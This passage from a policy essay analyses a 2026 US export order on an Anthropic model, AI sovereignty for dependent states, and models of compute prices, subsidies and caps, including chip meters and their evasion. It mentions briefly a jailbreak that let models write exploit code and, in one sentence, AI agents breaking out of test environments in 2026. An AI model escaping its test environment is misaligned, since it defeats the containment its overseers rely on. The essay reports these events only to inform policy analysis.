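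Legion said that losing access had significantly harmed its business. The ban also covered cyber defenders working for America's international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Some American operators of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, while foreign defenders had to wait until at least July. The ban applied to British users even though their government had helped to test Fable 5.

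Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him, since Americans also lost access and the department backed down within three weeks. But a hospital in Lyon that loses access to its model mid-project has the same problem whatever the US government intended.

The next order could fall more heavily on foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort users by nationality, Americans will keep their access and have less reason to object, which would make it politically easier for the government to issue another order.

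### Did rivals gain?

The day after the ban, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say these releases and promotions were not a coincidence.

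They are probably right about the marketing. But competitive models take time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order. The ban may have changed the slogan and perhaps the release date, but it cannot be why Z.ai built the model. The timing of the release also does not show that customers switched.

The cited growth in Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter traffic began in late 2024, long before the order, and a comparison over more than a year can't isolate the effect of 19 days. CEPA's claim that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers is plausible, but the OpenRouter figure can't confirm it.

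A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign customers with its American ones before and after June. Both groups lost Fable 5 at the same time, so they had the same reason to try something else for a few weeks. Only the foreign customers had reason to fear that the next order would single them out. If they moved more of their work to other developers than the American customers did, and kept it there, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much trust Anthropic lost because of the order.

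Some of the immediate gain probably went to American models, since Fable 5's customers could switch to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without installing anything. The slower effects could be larger. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare the order with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If a government decided in June 2026 to rely less on American AI, the change might not appear in usage data for years.

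### A safety check or a burden on one firm

The order's one strength as a safety check was that it absorbed all the competitive pressure on the decision about when to bring back Fable 5. Once the department required a licence, Anthropic could not bring the model back sooner to respond to a rival's upcoming launch. Within three weeks, Anthropic had also built a safeguard that it might not have hurried to build otherwise.

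It is unclear how much danger the order removed. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including GPT-5.5, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5 that evening. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the flaw down. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if officials thought those abilities intolerable.

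Another explanation is that officials feared a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Tech Policy Press cautions that this account rests on a single source, but it would explain why the order targeted foreigners. Concern about a jailbreak alone wouldn't explain this, because a jailbreak is just as useful to criminals in the United States. The order stopped them only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

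By burdening one firm, the order could have reversed the sequence in which the two models were released. The table shows how many days Fable 5 would have been on sale before GPT-5.6 in each case, assuming that OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June if nobody had asked it to wait.

| Government action | Fable 5's days on sale before GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Order to Anthropic only | 3 |
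| Order to Anthropic and request to OpenAI | 11 |

Without the government's request to OpenAI, customers could have bought GPT-5.6 but not Fable 5 from 26 June to 1 July. The request made up for more than half of the time Anthropic had lost. This was luck, because nothing in the law required the government to treat the two companies alike.

Anthropic says no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases. Recalling only some of these models also creates a bad incentive, because a developer could gain by reporting its competitor's flaws to officials. Amazon is unlikely to have acted on this incentive, since it is a major investor in Anthropic, but a direct rival would have a clear motive.

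A review that applied to all developers would remove most of this problem. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would face the same test, and if both could write the same exploit, both would stay on sale or both would go. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
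- How much skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two questions. A regulator should be wary of letting developers write this scale, because they could set the threshold for action just above the flaws in their own models. The first question also has the same weakness as marginal risk, since each dangerous model on the market makes the next one look less harmful.

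Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish technical thresholds for controlled models, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. That would be fairer than private letters, but an export control would still govern only foreigners' access, so it would not stop an American developer from releasing an unsafe model at home. The government would need a law from Congress to do that, because the president's June order on voluntary review rules out mandatory licensing.

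A common review has drawbacks too. It would not stop people from running Kimi K2.7 on their own machines, and it would be slower than a letter that takes effect the same evening, which matters if someone is already using a model to attack a power grid. A statute could keep the emergency letter but make it expire after, say, 14 days unless the government published its reasons and applied the same standard to comparable models.

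### What dependent states can do

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and can only prepare for losing access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the 50 top-ranked models all come from those two countries. National computing programmes can reduce this dependence, but they judge that no other state is on a credible path to training frontier models independently.

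They recommend cheaper protection. A government could use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It should store the model's parameters on its own machines, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as a paid service. It should also practise switching over. They estimate that the machines would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for competing at the frontier.

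The fallback would be weakest in cybersecurity, where these states most need it. In July, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Vetted defenders with access to a model like Mythos 5 might, but the June order cut them off.

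Even a weaker model would help with much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most attacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so spending money on fixing those probably improves security more today than spending it on training a model.

Open-weight models also carry a political risk. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government could stop its developers from publishing them. A government that had already stored the weights could keep using its copy, but that copy would gradually become outdated.

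The remaining option is diplomacy, and Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Some of these states have something to offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A small country without such an industry would do better to bargain as part of a group.

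If many governments move work to open-weight models, American developers will lose foreign revenue and face stronger competition for their remaining customers. An order meant to make one model safer could then increase competitive pressure on every American developer, including those that did not receive a letter.

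## Subsidies, prices and limits on computing power

Chip export controls make computing power more expensive for one side of a race. Governments also subsidise computing power, speed up or block the construction of data centres, and impose legal duties on those who use a lot of it. Developers need computing power both to make models more capable and to make them safe, so a change in its price could increase or reduce safety.

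### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Jensen and colleagues built their model mainly to study this question. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into Xₛ units for safety and Xₚ units for performance. Two production functions turn compute into performance p and a safety score s:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The three exponents do most of the work:

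- **α** is the percentage by which the safety score rises when the developer uses 1% more compute for safety.
- **β** is the same for performance. At β = 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its compute to double its performance.
- **θ** is the percentage by which the safety score falls when performance rises by 1%. It is high if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. It can be low or even negative for a product like a driverless car, which few people will buy unless it is safe.

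As in the earlier examples, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), where s is its safety score, so a score of 4 means an 80% chance of being safe. The main version of the model multiplies the two developers' chances of being safe, so if both score 4, the chance of no disaster is 64%. The winner receives 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody wins anything and each developer loses d. Each developer also pays for the compute it buys, whatever happens.

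For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If compute gets cheaper and each developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute multiplies its safety score by 2^α, but the extra performance divides the score by 2^(θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the score is multiplied by about 1.19 when θ = 0.5 and by about 0.84 when θ = 1.5. If both developers start with a safety score of 4, the chance of no disaster rises from 64% to 68% when θ = 0.5 and falls to 59% when θ = 1.5.

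In practice, developers wouldn't scale both inputs equally, because a new price also changes how they divide their compute. The table shows solutions to the model's equations for two identical developers that lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0), with A set so that the chance of no disaster starts at 64%.

| Price of compute | No disaster, θ = 0.5 | No disaster, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 62% |
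| Starting price | 64% | 64% |
| Double | 61% | 66% |

Even doubling the price of compute changes the chance of a safe outcome by only two or three percentage points. Both developers have less compute, so neither has much more reason to be careful. At θ = 1, the price has no effect on the chance of a safe outcome.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. As evidence on α and β, Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would put α/β near 1. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 suggest that θ is positive, since a more capable agent can find more ways out of a test environment. But expensive compute would help only if θ exceeded 1.

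### A discount for one developer

A government can also lower the price for just one developer. Suppose it halves the price for one of the two developers in the example with θ = 1.5. The favoured developer now wins 56% of the time and becomes slightly safer. Its rival, whose price hasn't changed, cuts corners on safety to keep up, and the chance of no disaster falls from 64% to 63.3%.

A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. As one developer's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This requires d to be above zero, since a developer sure to lose would otherwise have no reason to avoid a disaster. It also assumes that winning is worth the same however good the winning system is. If better performance earned more money or prestige in itself, a developer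 without serious rivals would still use some of its nearly free compute to improve performance. A government that gave such a subsidy would also have to accept a near-monopoly over frontier AI, which brings dangers that the model doesn't include.

Jensen and colleagues find that giving a modest subsidy to the most careful developer can backfire. If one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidizing it pushes the less careful one to cut more corners, and for many values of the exponents it is safer to subsidize the less careful one. That developer then has a lead and less need to cut corners, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidizing a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ in skill instead and θ is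 high, subsidizing the more productive one does less harm than subsidizing the other, though in the case they illustrate, giving no subsidy is safer still.

The model by Jensen and colleagues has a fixed set of developers, so the price of compute can't bring in new ones or drive any out. In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors raise the risk, which would count against a general subsidy. Jensen and colleagues also leave out researchers and data, and they assume that developers choose once, knowing everything about each other. Their equations were too complicated to solve in general, so they checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

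### Whose price do real policies change?

None of the main policies changes the price of compute equally for every developer in the race.

| Policy | Whose price changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies from Chinese cities | AI companies in the city | Down |
| National computing programmes | Domestic users and foreign partners | Down for them, possibly up for others while chips are scarce |
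| Faster US permits | Anyone building a data centre in the United States | Down, through shorter waits |
| Texas's pause on grid approvals | Builders waiting to connect to the state's main grid | Up, through longer waits |

Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) on computing subsidies for companies that offer services based on large models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. A frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Beijing's annual subsidy budget would pay for only a small part of one. The money matters more to companies that adapt existing models for, say, hospitals or law firms. In the paper's model, which is about consumers and not safety, such subsidies benefit customers only when compute and data preparation are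 already fairly cheap.

The sums are far larger in some states without a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has agreed on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with the United States. Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion. The EU wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, the American data centre that Elon Musk's company uses for its Grok models. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

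These programmes probably add few contenders for the lead. About 70% of the national projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and nearly all of them run on American chips. The Emirates also had to accept limits on working with China. Such a programme may lower costs for an American developer that rents the new machines. India and Kenya have more modest aims. India supports models trained on its own languages, and Kenya offers geothermal power to foreign data-centre companies.

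The United States supports data centres mostly by reducing delays. A presidential order of July 2025 told federal agencies to review permits for qualifying projects faster (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 goes further by limiting who can sue to stop a project on environmental grounds. According to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026), the law also requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply. Developers therefore get their compute sooner but may pay more for power. The White House presented the law partly as a way to compete with China.

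States compete for data centres too. Texas exempts qualifying equipment from its 6.25% sales tax if the owner invests at least $200 million over five years and creates 20 jobs. On $10 billion of equipment, the exemption is worth $625 million, but a 6% price cut for both developers in the example above would change the chance of avoiding disaster by less than half a percentage point.

### Local limits on data centres

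In August 2026 Texas stopped approving new grid connections for data centres until regulators had audited every data centre in the queue. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audits, which cover each data centre's finances, power and water use, and effects on neighbours. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of this. In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

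The halt on environmental permits ended in November, shortly after Abbott lost re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause until legislators pass stricter laws. The grid operator was due to present its full findings on 10 December, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

New York has paused permits for the largest data centres for up to a year, though the state had attracted few of them. A trade association replied that the investment would go elsewhere, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. This is the usual threat in regulatory competition, but voters worried about their electricity bills were pushing politicians of both parties to restrict data centres.

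Such a pause doesn't affect developers that already have working data centres. The Texas order might also not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside the main grid (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). It therefore affects developers that planned to expand through the Texas grid. One of the first projects to get a permit in November was a $24 billion data centre for SpaceX, the company behind Grok (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

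The earlier example of two developers shows how an uneven delay could weaken safety. Each started with one unit of compute and put 0.33 into performance and 0.67 into safety. If one developer is stuck in the queue while the other expands and doubles its performance compute to 0.67, the stuck developer's best response is to cut its safety compute from 0.67 to 0.61. A pause in one state would usually have a smaller effect, since developers can build in other states. Still, a pause is not a reliable way to make AI safer, and Abbott and Hochul gave reasons other than AI safety for their orders.

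### Limits on the amount of compute

Lawmakers can also regulate how much compute a developer uses. A threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, only imposes duties on larger training runs, while a cap forbids them. In the United States, an order that President Biden signed in 2023 set a reporting threshold, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours.

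In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a cap that binds both developers improves safety much more than a price rise does. The table below shows the same example with the compute that each developer can put into performance halved. Each can still choose how much compute it buys for safety.

| Policy for both developers | No disaster, θ = 0.5 | No disaster, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
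| Double the price | 61% | 66% |
| Halve performance compute | 68% | 74% |

Raising the price of computing power also makes safety work more expensive. A cap on compute used for performance does not, so it helps whenever θ is above zero. But a regulator would have to distinguish performance compute from safety compute, and the same training run often serves both. A cap on all training compute would be easier to check but would also limit some safety work. Under either cap, a developer could still shorten the tests on a finished model.

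A cap on only one developer's computing power would help its rivals, much as a safety minimum that applies only at home can, so most proposals for caps are international. One, which supporters call a "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine limits built into chips with licences and a register of chip owners. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed whether engineers could build the tools such proposals need, and rated 20 of them by how close they are to use.

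| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings, inspections of data centres |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Identity checks on cloud customers, registers of advanced chips |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them electronically |

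The European threshold depends on developers' own reports. Cloud records could help check these reports, because training uses power and networks in a recognisable way. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when customers weren't trying to hide it. A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 smaller runs. Catching this would require the cloud companies to share information about their customers.

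A meter inside the chip would be harder to avoid, and it could enforce a cap directly:

1. A regulator sends the chip a signed licence for a certain number of operations.
2. A circuit on the chip subtracts each operation from this allowance.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops, or slows to perhaps 1% of its normal speed, until it receives another licence.

One design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another would put a single guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but could slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in Nvidia's H100, but engineers designed those to find faults, so an owner could tamper with them through the chip's software.

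A state with a good laboratory could defeat any meter. Ansari argues that meters don't have to withstand every attack, as long as tampering costs ordinary companies more than compliance and leaves traces that inspectors can find. Politics may be a bigger obstacle, because few governments would buy chips that the US government could switch off. A treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, though nobody has worked out the details.

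Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The plan also relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, as they do today, but China is spending heavily to change that.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the amount needed about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If chip meters came into wide use in five and a half years, a cap set at the size of today's largest training runs would by then allow models that would take about 300 times that much compute to train today.

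Developers can also get round a limit on training without new discoveries. They can train a large model that they never release and distil it into a smaller one below the threshold. They can fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Or they can use more compute for each answer from a finished model, which improves its results without more training. They could also spread a training run over ordinary internet connections, but start-ups have done this only for models with up to 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

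Some critics of the EU's threshold would raise it to 10²⁶, because frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months and a growing number of ordinary models now exceed it. Others call it obsolete because capable models can stay below it. A threshold set at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run would rise as those runs grew, and regulators could add smaller models that did well on tests of dangerous capabilities. This approach would be less predictable for developers and would still depend on honest reports.

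A cap on computing power poses a harder problem, because it has to fall to keep capabilities where they are. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop within four years to about 1.6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Far more companies could afford a training run of that size, so inspectors would have many more places to watch.

A fixed cap on the size of training runs could still slow a race. If runs double in size every six months and better algorithms double what developers get from the same amount of computing power every eight months, effective computing power at the frontier grows about 11-fold a year. Under the cap, it would grow about 2.8-fold. The real figure could be lower, because researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, or higher, because rivals that couldn't build bigger models would assign more staff to improving their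 methods. Progress would then depend on methods that inspectors can't see from outside a data centre, so developers and governments would know less about how far ahead their rivals were.
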